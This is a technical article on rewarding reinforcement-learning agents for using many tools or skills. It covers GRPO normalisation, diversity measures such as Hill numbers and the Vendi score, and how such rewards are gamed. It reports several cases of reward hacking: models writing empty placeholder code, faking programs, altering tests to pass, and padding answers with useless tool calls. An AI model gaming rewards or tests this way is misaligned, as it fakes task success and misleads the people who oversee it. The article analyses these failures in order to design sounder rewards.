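# Rewarding reinforcement learning agents for using many skills, and how such rewards are gamed

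## What it means to reward an agent for using many skills

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Most of the score usually depends on whether the program did its task. Some designers add a breadth bonus, which grows with the number or variety of different skills the program uses. They hope this will keep the program from settling on one habit and prepare it for new tasks.

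An agent can often earn such a reward without doing anything useful. In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded an image question-answering model for writing code, and it ended up writing code blocks that contained only placeholder comments. They rewarded the model for using a tool at all, which is simpler than rewarding variety, but the problem is much the same.

### Policies, episodes and rewards

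An agent is a program that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end state. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) defines an episode the same way for agents that control heating and cooling in buildings. A trajectory, or rollout, is the ordered record of states and actions in a single run.

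A reward is a number, which OpenAI's introduction to the field, *Part 1*, describes as a signal of how good or bad the current state of the world is. *Part 1* calls the sum of an episode's rewards the return. Often a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) writes as the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

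In much of the recent work on rewarding tool use, the policy is a large language model. Its actions are stretches of text, some of which call a tool such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. The environment runs the call and returns the result, and the model continues from there. The reward usually comes at the end, as a sum of several terms. In the first training runs of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, one rule checked whether the final answer was correct, another checked whether the model had laid out its reasoning in the required format, and the two counted equally. A breadth bonus adds another term to such a sum. The training algorithm receives only the total, so a point for variety has the same effect as a point for a correct answer.

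### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

A total on its own says little, because a score that is excellent on a hard question may be poor on an easy one. The algorithm needs something to compare it with. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, trains a second model to predict how well the policy should do, and that model is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy answers the same question several times and the average of those attempts serves as the yardstick. If a group holds $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of rollout $i$ is

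$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it did better than its group, and less likely if its advantage is negative. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts per question, *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, and *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used eight to train ParaManager, a small language model that splits a problem into parts and hands them to tools and other models.

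Suppose two rollouts out of eight are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on how one computes the standard deviation. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Yuan and colleagues removed such questions before training.

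The way GRPO assigns credit matters for anyone who adds a bonus. When the reward comes only at the end, basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a pointless tool call in a successful rollout becomes more likely along with the useful steps around it.

The other feature is the division by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but one rollout earns a bonus of 0.1, its advantage is about 2.65, larger than that of a correct answer in the earlier example. The advantage would be practically the same if the bonus were 1, so even a small bonus can do harm when nothing else in the group varies. *Kevin* (2025), on a model that writes programs for graphics processors, gives this as the likely reason why early versions learned to cheat. Where the model could not write a working program, the faked ones were probably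 the only ones with any reward, and normalisation would have reinforced them disproportionately. One can drop the division, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that rare correct answers to hard questions then have less influence on training.

### What counts as a skill

For a breadth bonus, a skill is a countable, reusable unit of behaviour, and an invocation is one use of a skill within an episode. Researchers use the word "skill" for rather different things.

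The clearest example of a skill is a tool that the agent calls by name. ParaManager lists eight, including a general reasoner, a reviewer that looks for errors, a tool that searches for evidence and one that writes and runs Python. Even counting these takes some judgement, because some of them overlap. The Python interpreter is listed as a separate tool but also runs inside the code-writing tool, and the search engine is listed separately but also runs inside the evidence searcher. One of the eight only ends the episode, and Yuan and colleagues don't count it.

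A skill can also be an entry in a library that the agent writes for itself. In Shi, Chen and colleagues' *Skill1* (2026), each entry consists of a strategy in ordinary language and a description of the situations to which it applies. The agent searches the library, picks one entry, attempts the task with its help and then writes a new entry, which is added only if the attempt succeeded. The library can hold 5,000 entries, but *Skill1* does not reward the agent for making it larger. The reward for writing an entry is the outcome of the task minus the past success score of the best entry already retrieved, so a success adds little reward when that score is already high.

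In skill discovery, finally, an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours without any task reward. These skills have no names or text. Instead, the policy receives a code along with the state and behaves differently depending on the code. Counting skills therefore means counting codes, and the count is meaningful only to the extent that the resulting behaviours differ.

### Where one looks for variety

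Whether an agent seems versatile can depend on whether variety is measured within an episode or across episodes. ParaManager measures it within an episode, giving a bonus to each rollout that uses at least three distinct tools. An agent that used the same three tools in the same order on every question would earn the bonus every time without being versatile, but one that picked the single right tool for each question would never earn it, even if the tool changed from question to question. In a design like Shi and colleagues', where the agent selects one library entry per attempt, variety can only be measured across episodes.

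*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) scores a whole group of sampled trajectories on how much they differ. The designer specifies descriptors, which are the features of a trajectory where variation matters for the task. The method then converts the group's score into a signal for each trajectory, because the training algorithm has to reward them one by one. A single trajectory can therefore be plain and still add to the variety of its group.

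Skills can also be spread across a set of policies. For example, eight agents might each master only one tool, a different one for each agent, so that the team can use all eight. Whether this meets the designer's needs depends on whether something will choose among the agents when a new task arrives.

Published figures do not always distinguish variety within an episode from variety across episodes. Yuan and colleagues report that no tool dominated ParaManager's calls after training. The code-writing tool accounted for 24.7%, the reviewer for 21.1%, a tool that pools several solutions for 20.4% and the Python interpreter for 18.1%. An agent could produce shares like these by mixing tools in every episode, or by using a single tool per episode and varying it by question. Their other measure, the average number of unique tools per trajectory, is the relevant one for the bonus they used.

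### Why designers pay for breadth

The argument for a breadth bonus begins with the fact that a policy produces its own training data. Suppose that early in training, the Python interpreter leads to correct answers slightly more often than search does. Rollouts that use Python then have higher advantages, so the next batch contains more of them and fewer that use search. Once no rollouts use search, the policy can't learn from comparing the two, even on questions where search would have been much better. The agent has stopped exploring, though it may still be far from its best possible performance.

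Yuan and colleagues call this path collapse. Without their diversity reward, the number of unique tools per trajectory fell quickly and stayed low, and accuracy levelled off early. With it, accuracy rose more steadily and ended higher. This is fairly direct support for the worry, but weaker support for rewarding the use of different tools. Half of the diversity reward went to rollouts that averaged at least 1.25 calls per round, regardless of which tools they called. The comparison removed both halves together, so it doesn't show how much the three-tool condition contributed.

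An agent can also collapse to using no tools. Before Hong and colleagues added any bonus in their experiment, the model tried to write code, mostly failed, and gradually switched to reasoning briefly and answering directly. Yuan and colleagues saw something similar when they skipped the initial stage of training on worked examples. An agent in this state needs an incentive to use any tool before it needs one to use a variety of them.

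The remaining motive is transfer, the agent's performance on tasks or environments that training did not include. An agent with several working methods could plausibly fall back on another when one fails, but so far researchers often hope for this benefit without having shown it. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* presents its approach as a step towards more robust and adaptable agents, and lists larger tool sets and more complex environment changes among the things still to try.

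### Reward hacking, and two bonuses that are easy to confuse

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designer wanted. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes reward hacking in coding agents whose reward depends on whether the repaired program passes its tests. An agent can pass by finding the original human fix or by altering the tests. The final state looks right in both cases, and only the agent's trajectory reveals the hack.

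Better models and stricter rules only partly prevent reward hacking. The *Kevin* team moved to a stronger model, then found that it optimised the easy parts of a program but not the part that mattered. The *DeepSeek-R1* team relied on fixed rules for reasoning tasks and refused to use neural networks as judges, because such judges had proved open to hacking. A count of distinct tools is also a fixed rule, and it can accurately record which tools an agent called, but it doesn't measure whether the calls helped. Agents therefore typically hack rewards for tool use through trivial invocations, which are calls that earn reward but contribute nothing to the result.

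How an agent games a bonus depends on exactly what the designer rewards. A tool-use bonus rewards calling any tool. One call is enough to earn it, and the model that Hong and colleagues trained settled on exactly one code block per question. A breadth bonus rewards using different tools, so an agent gaming it would probably spread its empty calls across several of them. The comment-only code blocks are good evidence that a model will make empty calls when calls are rewarded, but they don't show how often this happens when only calls to new tools are rewarded.

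More tool use does not bring more variety either. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of models that inspect images by cropping them, a tool-use bonus raised the rate of tool use to 100% but improved accuracy only marginally. The text of the rollouts grew more repetitive both with and without the bonus.

Some designs combine several bonuses. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) lists the required tools for each task. For required tools such as rotating or flipping an image, it gives the agent an equal share of a fixed total reward the first time the agent uses each one correctly. This resembles a breadth bonus, except that the designer decides in advance which tools the task requires. The agent also gets a tool-use bonus whenever it uses at least one optional tool and answers correctly.

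### A research assistant with eight tools

A made-up agent makes the effects of a breadth bonus easier to calculate. This one is a research assistant that answers factual questions using eight tools: web search, news search, a web page reader, a PDF reader, a calculator, a Python interpreter, a translator and a citation finder. Some of these overlap, as real tools do. News search returns much of what web search returns, and Python can do anything the calculator can.

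The assistant's reward for an episode is $R = C + 0.1K$, where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $K$ is the number of distinct tools it calls, from 0 to 8. A tool counts even if its result is irrelevant to the answer. A wrong answer with all eight tools therefore earns 0.8, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer without tools.

Suppose a user asks by what percentage a country's electricity exports grew between two years. One rollout finds the two figures by web search, divides them with the calculator, answers correctly and receives a reward of 1.2. Another does the same, then translates the word "export", opens a random PDF and makes one unnecessary call to each of the remaining four tools. It gives the same answer but receives a reward of 1.8. If both are in the same GRPO group, the padded rollout has the higher advantage, regardless of what the other rollouts did.

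## Choosing what to count and how to measure diversity

To give an agent a bonus of 0.1 for each distinct tool it uses, the designer has to draw up a list of tools and choose how to turn a record of calls into a number. Both decisions affect how easily the agent can earn the bonus by padding the record with unnecessary calls.

### The list of skills fixes the score

The research assistant's honest answer to the electricity question earned a bonus of 0.2 for using web search and the calculator. Suppose it searched once for each figure. An engineer then splits web search into two tools, one for pages from the past year and one for older pages. If one figure is recent and the other old, the same searches now use both tools, and the bonus rises to 0.3 with no change in behaviour. If the engineer had instead put all eight tools behind a single command line, the bonus could never exceed 0.1, however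 varied the work.

Near-copies also make padding easier to learn. An agent that can already call web search only has to send the same query to news search to collect a second bonus. If the bonus counts entries in a library that the agent writes, the agent can create near-copies itself by saving one routine under two names.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring the diversity of texts. It divides diversity into three components, following earlier work. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items fall into them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. For an agent, the categories are skills and the items are invocations of those skills.

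Measuring any of the three requires first deciding how to assign items to categories. Su and colleagues list three options: using existing labels, running a clustering algorithm, or treating every item as its own category. Tool names are existing labels, but counting them gives full credit for near-copies of a tool. Clustering calls by what they do could merge the near-copies, but the score would depend on the algorithm's settings. If every call were its own category, the agent could raise its score by rephrasing a search query, because each version would count as a separate skill.

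### Hill numbers

Richness, the number of tools used at least once, does not reflect how often each one is used. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species. For example, *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) notes that there are eight species of great apes, but 99.99% of the individuals are human, so it is arguably more accurate to say that there is effectively one species.

Hill numbers, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973, also take balance into account. Let $p_i$ be the share of invocations that go to skill $i$. The Hill number of order $q$ is

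$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

where the sum covers only the skills that the agent used. The higher the order $q$, the less a rarely used skill adds.

At $q = 0$ every used skill adds 1 to the sum, so $D_0$ is richness. At $q = 1$ the exponent is undefined, but the formula approaches a limit, the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$$D_1 = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

At $q = 2$ the formula gives the inverse Simpson measure, $D_2 = 1/\sum_i p_i^2$. The sum is the probability that two invocations drawn at random, with replacement, use the same skill. As $q$ grows without limit, the Hill number approaches 1 divided by the largest share, so only the most-used skill matters.

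If an agent uses $n$ skills equally often, every Hill number equals $n$. For orders above zero, any imbalance brings the Hill number below $n$, so one can read it as an effective number of skills.

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) points out that Shannon entropy measures uncertainty, while its exponential measures diversity. If an agent's bonus is proportional to the entropy, moving from one tool to two equally used tools adds 0.69 units, but moving from seven to eight adds only 0.13. With the exponential, each move adds 1. Raw entropy is harder to interpret, but it gives an agent that already uses several tools much less reason to add more just to raise its bonus.

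### What padding costs

Suppose the research assistant makes 100 calls on a long question, 93 of them to web search and one to each of the other seven tools. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the calls.

| Calls | Richness ($D_0$) | Exponential of entropy ($D_1$) | Inverse Simpson ($D_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to web search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 93 to web search, 1 to each other tool | 8 | 1.48 | 1.16 |
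| 93 to web search, 6 to each other tool | 8 | 3.41 | 2.05 |
| The same number to all eight tools | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The easiest way to raise richness is to call each unused tool once. Seven trivial calls take the assistant from the lowest possible score to the highest. Richness does not depend on how often the agent uses a tool, or on whether two tools do nearly the same thing.

The other two measures reward one-off calls much less. After 93 web searches, the first call to a new tool adds 1 to richness, about 0.06 to the exponential of the entropy and about 0.02 to inverse Simpson. Inverse Simpson rises so little because it depends mainly on the largest share, which even seven extra calls barely change. To bring it above 2, the assistant would need about 40 trivial calls spread over the other tools. To bring every measure to 8 while keeping its 93 searches, it would need 651 such calls.

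The agent could also raise its score by searching less. One call to each of the eight tools scores 8 on every measure, because Hill numbers depend only on each tool's share of the calls, not on the total. The easiest way for an agent to get a high $D_1$ or $D_2$ is therefore often to call its most useful tool less. Richness doesn't create this incentive, because a ninety-third search doesn't lower it. If hard questions take many searches, a bonus for balance could make the agent worse at answering them.

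$D_1$ and $D_2$ also give little protection against one-off calls in short episodes. When an unpadded answer takes only two or three calls, a single trivial call is a large share of the total. The padded answer to the electricity question used nine calls, if it made two web searches and called each other tool once. Its $D_1$ is then about 7.7 and its $D_2$ about 7.4, compared with a richness of 8, so replacing richness with either measure would barely reduce its bonus.

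No order suits every purpose. Suppose the assistant needs the translator for only one question in a hundred, and the designer pools the calls from all questions. A high order gives the translator almost no weight, even though the assistant would fail on those questions without it. A low order gives the translator more weight, but it gives the same weight to a tool that the assistant calls just as often for no reason.

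The choice of order $q$ often changes which of two collections counts as more diverse. Leinster cites counts of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, where the ranking depends on the order for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. He recommends plotting $D_q$ against $q$, partly because researchers could otherwise pick whichever order supports the conclusion they want. This is good advice for judging a trained agent, but a reward has to be a single number, so the designer still has to choose an order or a way of combining several.

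### Near-copies and the Vendi score

Hill numbers treat any two skills as having nothing in common, so they all depend on how finely someone has divided the list. In one of Leinster's examples, three species have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and biologists then reclassify the largest as two species with shares of 0.3 each. The Hill number of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although the animals are the same. With a similarity of 0.9 between the two new species, the corresponding figure rises only to about 1.75.

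Leinster argues that ignoring similarity is itself a choice, and that it overestimates diversity. One way to set the similarity of two species is to list some traits and calculate the share that both species have or both lack. A designer could do the same for tools, with traits such as whether a tool runs code or retrieves documents.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, build an effective number from such similarities. For a collection of $n$ items, one fills an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of each pair, putting 1 on the diagonal because each item is identical to itself. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, a condition which ensures that its eigenvalues are not negative. Dividing $K$ by $n$ makes the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ sum to 1, so that one can treat them like shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

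$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If all $n$ items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If the items have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. For tool use, the items can be individual calls, with two calls to the same tool counting as identical.

Consider two equally used skills with a similarity of 0.9. The normalised matrix is

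$$\frac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

If an agent has one skill and a near-copy of it, with a similarity of 0.9 between them, the normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, and the Vendi score is about 1.22. The near-copy therefore adds about 0.22 to the effective number of skills, whereas a completely different skill would add 1.

Even this figure depends on the method. Leinster describes another family of measures, developed with Christina Cobbold, in which two equally used skills of similarity $z$ count as $2/(1+z)$. At a similarity of 0.9, adding the near-copy raises the count from 1 to only about 1.05. At a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi score is about 1.75 and the Leinster and Cobbold measure is about 1.33. Using the Vendi score as the reward therefore rewards overlapping skills considerably more than using the Leinster and Cobbold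 measure.

For the research assistant, the designer might set a similarity of 0.9 between web search and news search, the same between the calculator and Python, and 0 between all other pairs. The Vendi score for the 93 searches and seven single calls is then about 1.40, compared with a $D_1$ of 1.48. If the agent spreads its calls evenly over all eight tools, the score is about 6.25 instead of 8. Giving each of the four overlapping tools about 9% of the calls and each of the other four about 16% raises it slightly, to 6.44. The easiest way to raise the Vendi score is thus to make trivial calls to the tools that the designer considers least alike, and most of the reward for padding remains.

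Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend the Vendi Score to every order $q$. When different skills have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the shares of use and the scores equal the Hill numbers. In one of their examples, a collection has four kinds of item, one of them very rare, and the score is about 3 at order 1 and closer to 4 at lower orders. For evaluating image generators, they recommend small orders to measure diversity and infinite order to detect duplicates. In a breadth bonus, the sensitivity of low orders to rare items has a drawback, because a one-off trivial call is also a rare item.

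The similarities assigned to species can change which of two communities ranks as more diverse. Leinster gives counts of butterflies in the canopy and the understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. If we treat every species as unrelated, the canopy is at least as diverse at every order. If species of the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the understorey is more diverse at most orders, because most of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus. Changing the similarities between tools could reverse the ranking of two agents in the same way.

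It also matters who controls the information used to set the similarities. A designer can set them by hand for eight tools, but a growing skill library would need an automatic method, such as comparing the text of the entries. An agent that writes its own entries could then make a copy of an existing skill look new by describing it in different words.

### Scoring learned behaviours with VendiRL

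Skills that an agent discovers for itself have no names or descriptions, so researchers have to measure their similarity from behaviour. In *VendiRL*, Lintunen (2025) compares skills by the trajectories they produce and calls the resulting Vendi score the effective number of unique skills.

In one demonstration, Lintunen takes five trajectories from each of an agent's eight skills. He estimates the region that each skill covers by drawing a sphere around every observation, large enough to reach one of its near neighbours. The similarity of two skills depends on how many observations from each fall inside the other's region. Eight random skills score 2.646, while eight skills trained to be distinguishable score 7.617, out of a maximum of 8. Because random behaviour already counts as more than two and a half skills, a score of 2.6 would be poor evidence that an agent had learned anything.

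VendiRL also uses the score directly as a reward. The agent stores the latest trajectory from each skill and follows one skill at a time. At each step it recalculates how similar that skill is to the others, and its reward is the new Vendi score for the whole set. In one variant, the reward is the change in the score since the previous step.

What the agent learns depends on the similarity function. Lintunen trained sets of eight skills in a simple two-dimensional environment, using three different functions:

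- Cosine similarity compares the directions of the skills' average positions from the origin, and it made the skills fan out at different angles.
- A function based on the distance between average positions made the skills move away from one another.
- A function that compares how widely each trajectory spreads made some skills roam further than others.

Each function also gives the agent an easy way to raise its score. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on distance from the origin, so skills that take tiny steps in different directions can count as very different. The function based on spread doesn't measure location, so the agent could score well by wandering over a small area with one skill and a large area with another, even if neither skill is useful. The function based on distance doesn't measure what the agent does at its destination.

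Lintunen warns that skill discovery methods can produce "trivially diverse skills" when the features they compare are poorly chosen, and says that VendiRL does not fully solve this problem. It does let a designer include knowledge of what matters for later tasks. He did not test whether the skills it produces help on such tasks, so his results show only that the reward can shape behaviour.

### When greater difference lowers the score

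*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) proposes three requirements for measuring the diversity of a fixed-size collection. The score should rise when items move further apart, rise when a duplicate is replaced with anything new, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures the paper reviews, including similarity-based ones, meets all three.

Their example for the Vendi score uses cosine similarity between three points on a circle. Moving one of the outer points further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916, because the score treats opposite directions as if they were the same. Two exactly opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1 and a Vendi score of 1, which is also the score for two identical directions. An agent rewarded this way would prefer behaviours at right angles to each other over opposite ones. A designer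 can avoid this fault by choosing a similarity function that is never negative.

The Leinster and Cobbold measures have a different fault. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give a case in which moving one point exactly onto another raises the score, because the move also takes that point further from a third. An agent could therefore earn more reward by merging two of its skills.

The average distance between pairs of behaviours is a simpler and very common measure, but it is even easier to exploit. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place 16 points in a square. Stacking four points in each corner gives the highest possible average, 0.91, while an arrangement that spreads them over the square gets 0.71. An agent with 16 skill codes could therefore reach the maximum with only four behaviours, if they were extreme enough.

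Su and colleagues also found that several measures work better than average distance. They tested measures on sets of 10,000 items in which only variety, balance or disparity changed, and checked whether the scores moved in the right direction. Several beat average distance on all three components, and graph entropy did best overall. But these tests used fixed collections of data. An agent in training keeps changing its behaviour to raise the score, so it can find arrangements that a benchmark doesn't contain.

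Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that meet all their requirements, but both require too much computation to be practical. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) gives a measure that meets the same requirements for points in ordinary Euclidean space. Its score rises when any new point is added but doesn't change when an exact duplicate is added. This would stop an agent from earning more reward with exact copies, but a useless behaviour still counts as a new point if it differs at all from the others.

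### What the score leaves out

All of these measures depend on some combination of which skills the agent used, how often it used them, and how different they were. None of them accounts for the effect of a call. If one rollout opens a PDF that contains the export figure and another opens a random PDF, the two can have identical counts and similarities, in which case they receive the same diversity score.

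Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. Correctness is the obvious quality measure for the research assistant, but the padded rollout also gave the correct answer. A better diversity measure can reduce the reward for some padding by giving little weight to one-off calls in long episodes and discounting near-copies, but an agent that spreads useless calls over sufficiently different tools will still score highly. To find out whether opening the PDF helped, the designer needs a contribution test, which checks whether the result would have been worse without that call.

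## Working out what a breadth bonus makes optimal

Before training an agent, a designer can calculate which behaviour would earn the most reward. So far, the research assistant's calls have carried no penalty, but real calls take time and money, so suppose that each call reduces the reward slightly.

### When padding pays

The reward for an episode is then

$$R = C + \beta K - cN$$

where $C$ (correctness) and $K$ (the number of distinct tools) are as before, $N$ is the total number of calls, $\beta$ is the bonus per distinct tool and $c$ is the cost per call. If the agent answers correctly with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p + \beta K - cN$.

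Suppose the agent adds one call to a tool that it hasn't used and doesn't need. This raises both $K$ and $N$ by 1. It may also do some harm, for example by filling the model's context with irrelevant text. If it lowers the probability of success by $\delta$, the expected reward changes by $\beta - c - \delta$. Padding therefore pays whenever

$$\beta > c + \delta$$

Suppose the bonus $\beta$ is 0.1 per distinct tool and the penalty $c$ is 0.02 per call. An honest run makes one web search and one calculation and is correct 80% of the time, so it earns 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.96 on average. A padded run calls each of the eight tools once and is correct 78% of the time, so it earns 0.78 + 0.80 − 0.16 = 1.42. Each of the six extra calls lowers the success rate by about 0.33 percentage points and adds a penalty of 0.02, so padding raises the average reward whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.023.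 With $\beta$ at 0.1, the padded run would still earn as much as the honest one if the extra calls cut its success rate to 32%.

The designer could lower the bonus until it is smaller than the penalty for a call. At $\beta = 0.015$, the first call to each tool lowers the reward by a net 0.005 instead of 0.02. The agent then benefits from calling a new tool if doing so raises its success rate by more than half a percentage point, but not from adding a useless call. This encourages the agent only modestly to try new tools, probably much less than most designers of a breadth bonus intend.

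A larger penalty for each call also stops padding, but it applies to useful calls too. At a penalty of 0.1 per call, ten searches on a hard question would cancel the reward for a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by penalising ParaManager's tool use only once it exceeds a target budget. However, the agent can still pad its calls without penalty until it reaches the target.

### Success gating and thresholds

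Success gating gives the bonus only for a correct answer. The expected reward becomes $p(1 + \beta K) - cN$, which is 0.92 for the honest run and 1.244 for the padded one. The padded run still earns more, and the bonus above which it does so rises only from about 0.023 to about 0.030.

Gating removes the reward for using many tools and still answering wrongly. A wrong answer that uses all eight tools earns 0.64 without gating and −0.16 with it. Gating also discourages padding on questions that the agent usually gets wrong. If the agent's success rate is $p$, the expected bonus for one more tool is at most $\beta p$, which is less than the penalty for the call when $p$ is below 20%. Gating makes little difference on questions that the agent almost always gets right.

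If the bonus counts only tools that contributed to the answer, the padded run earns 0.78 + 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.82, less than the honest run's 0.96. Each useless call then lowers the reward by $c + \delta$ and earns no bonus, so padding isn't worthwhile however large the bonus is. This works only if the agent can't game the test for contribution.

A designer might instead give a fixed bonus for using enough tools, as Yuan and colleagues did with their three-tool condition. Suppose the assistant earns 0.3 for using at least three tools and nothing for using fewer. The honest run now earns 0.76. One useless call to a third tool raises this to about 1.04 because it triggers the whole bonus. Further calls only lower the reward, so the best policy makes just enough useless calls to reach three tools.

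More generally, if a question needs $k$ tools and the threshold is $m > k$, padding increases the agent's reward when the lump sum is greater than $(m-k)(c+\delta)$. A threshold limits the number of useless calls, but it makes the last missing tool much more valuable than a bonus per tool would. The table assumes that each useless call does equal harm.

| Reward added to $C - cN$ | Two useful tools | One useless tool added | Six useless tools added |
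|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 per distinct tool | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 per distinct tool, if the answer is correct | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 per contributing tool | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 for at least three tools | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.92 |

### Why a small bonus need not stay small under GRPO

These figures are expected rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages, and its division by the standard deviation can inflate a small bonus in a group of correct answers as well as in a group of wrong ones. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct and four of them also collect a bonus $b$. The mean reward is $1 + b/2$. Every reward is $b/2$ away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also $b/2$, and the advantages are

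$$A = \frac{\pm\, b/2}{b/2} = \pm 1$$

Only the sign of $b$ affects the advantage, because its size cancels out. If the reward penalizes calls, $b$ is the net gain from padding, so a gain of 0.001 gives the padded rollouts an advantage of +1 and a loss of 0.001 gives them −1.

In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, where half of each receive a bonus of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.5. A correct answer therefore raises a rollout's advantage by about 2, and the bonus raises it by about 0.2. In the all-correct group, the bonus raises the advantage by 2, so it matters as much there as correctness does in the mixed group.

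The influence of a bonus therefore depends on how often correctness varies within a group. As the agent improves, more groups contain only correct answers. The agent would learn nothing from these groups without a bonus, but with one it learns to collect the bonus. Success gating doesn't prevent this, because every answer is correct. These groups also don't show that padding lowers the success rate on average, so the padded rollouts have the higher advantage whenever $\beta$ exceeds $c$.

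Removing questions that are too easy helps only as long as they can be identified. Yuan and colleagues used a separate, larger model to identify them before training, so some of the remaining questions could still have become too easy as ParaManager improved.

Others have found related effects with different rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the answers when the rewards were noisy scores from a learned reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates, and this bound grows as the variance of a prompt's rewards shrinks.

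*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tests the division with a diversity bonus that rewards varied answers rather than varied tools. Training settles at a balance between two answers, and the division shifted that balance by up to 0.19. A trained model with nine billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted balance. The size of the shift varied irregularly with group size, so a designer can't easily correct for it by adjusting the bonus.

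Several variants of GRPO keep a small bonus small:

- Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a bonus of 0.1, the advantages in the all-correct group are ±0.05.
- RLOO, or Reinforce Leave-One-Out, subtracts the mean of the other rollouts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is the same as Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor. For eight rollouts the factor is 8/7, so the advantages are about ±0.057.
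- *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes a version that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions. If that is 0.4, the advantages are ±0.125. This keeps the bonus in proportion to correctness across the batch, but the amplification returns if the agent answers nearly every question in the batch correctly.

Dropping the division can worsen results when the reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained small language models to call tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, compared with 0% without the division, which also slightly lowered average accuracy. GDPO's method normalises each reward separately, and it did better than both on format and accuracy. Normalising a breadth bonus separately would remove its scale in every group where it varies, so the designer would have to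 make it small again with a weight applied afterwards.

### Keeping track of the skills already used

A bonus for distinct skills also breaks a standard assumption of reinforcement learning, that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Calling the translator earns 0.1 the first time and nothing the second time, even if everything else is the same. The state therefore has to include a record of which skills the agent has already used.

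The record must identify which tools the agent has used, because a total of three doesn't show whether the translator was one of them. With eight tools, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible sets, which is manageable, but each additional tool doubles the number. A skill library of 5,000 entries has $2^{5000}$ possible sets.

*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) studies a broader class of rewards with diminishing returns, such as a drone's reward for photographing an area it hasn't covered. It proves that, under common assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible reward on all such problems. This is a worst-case result, but a method that rewards each action for what it adds to the total worked well in the paper's experiments.

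A language model usually has the episode's earlier calls in its context, so it may already have the record it needs for a bonus counted within an episode. ParaManager's state, for example, includes the history of its reasoning, its calls and their results. But if the designer counts skills across episodes, the context won't include the skills the agent used on earlier questions. The same call could then earn a bonus in one episode and nothing in another, with no difference in the policy's input.

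### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide learning, and it can easily change which behaviour is optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an agent on a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

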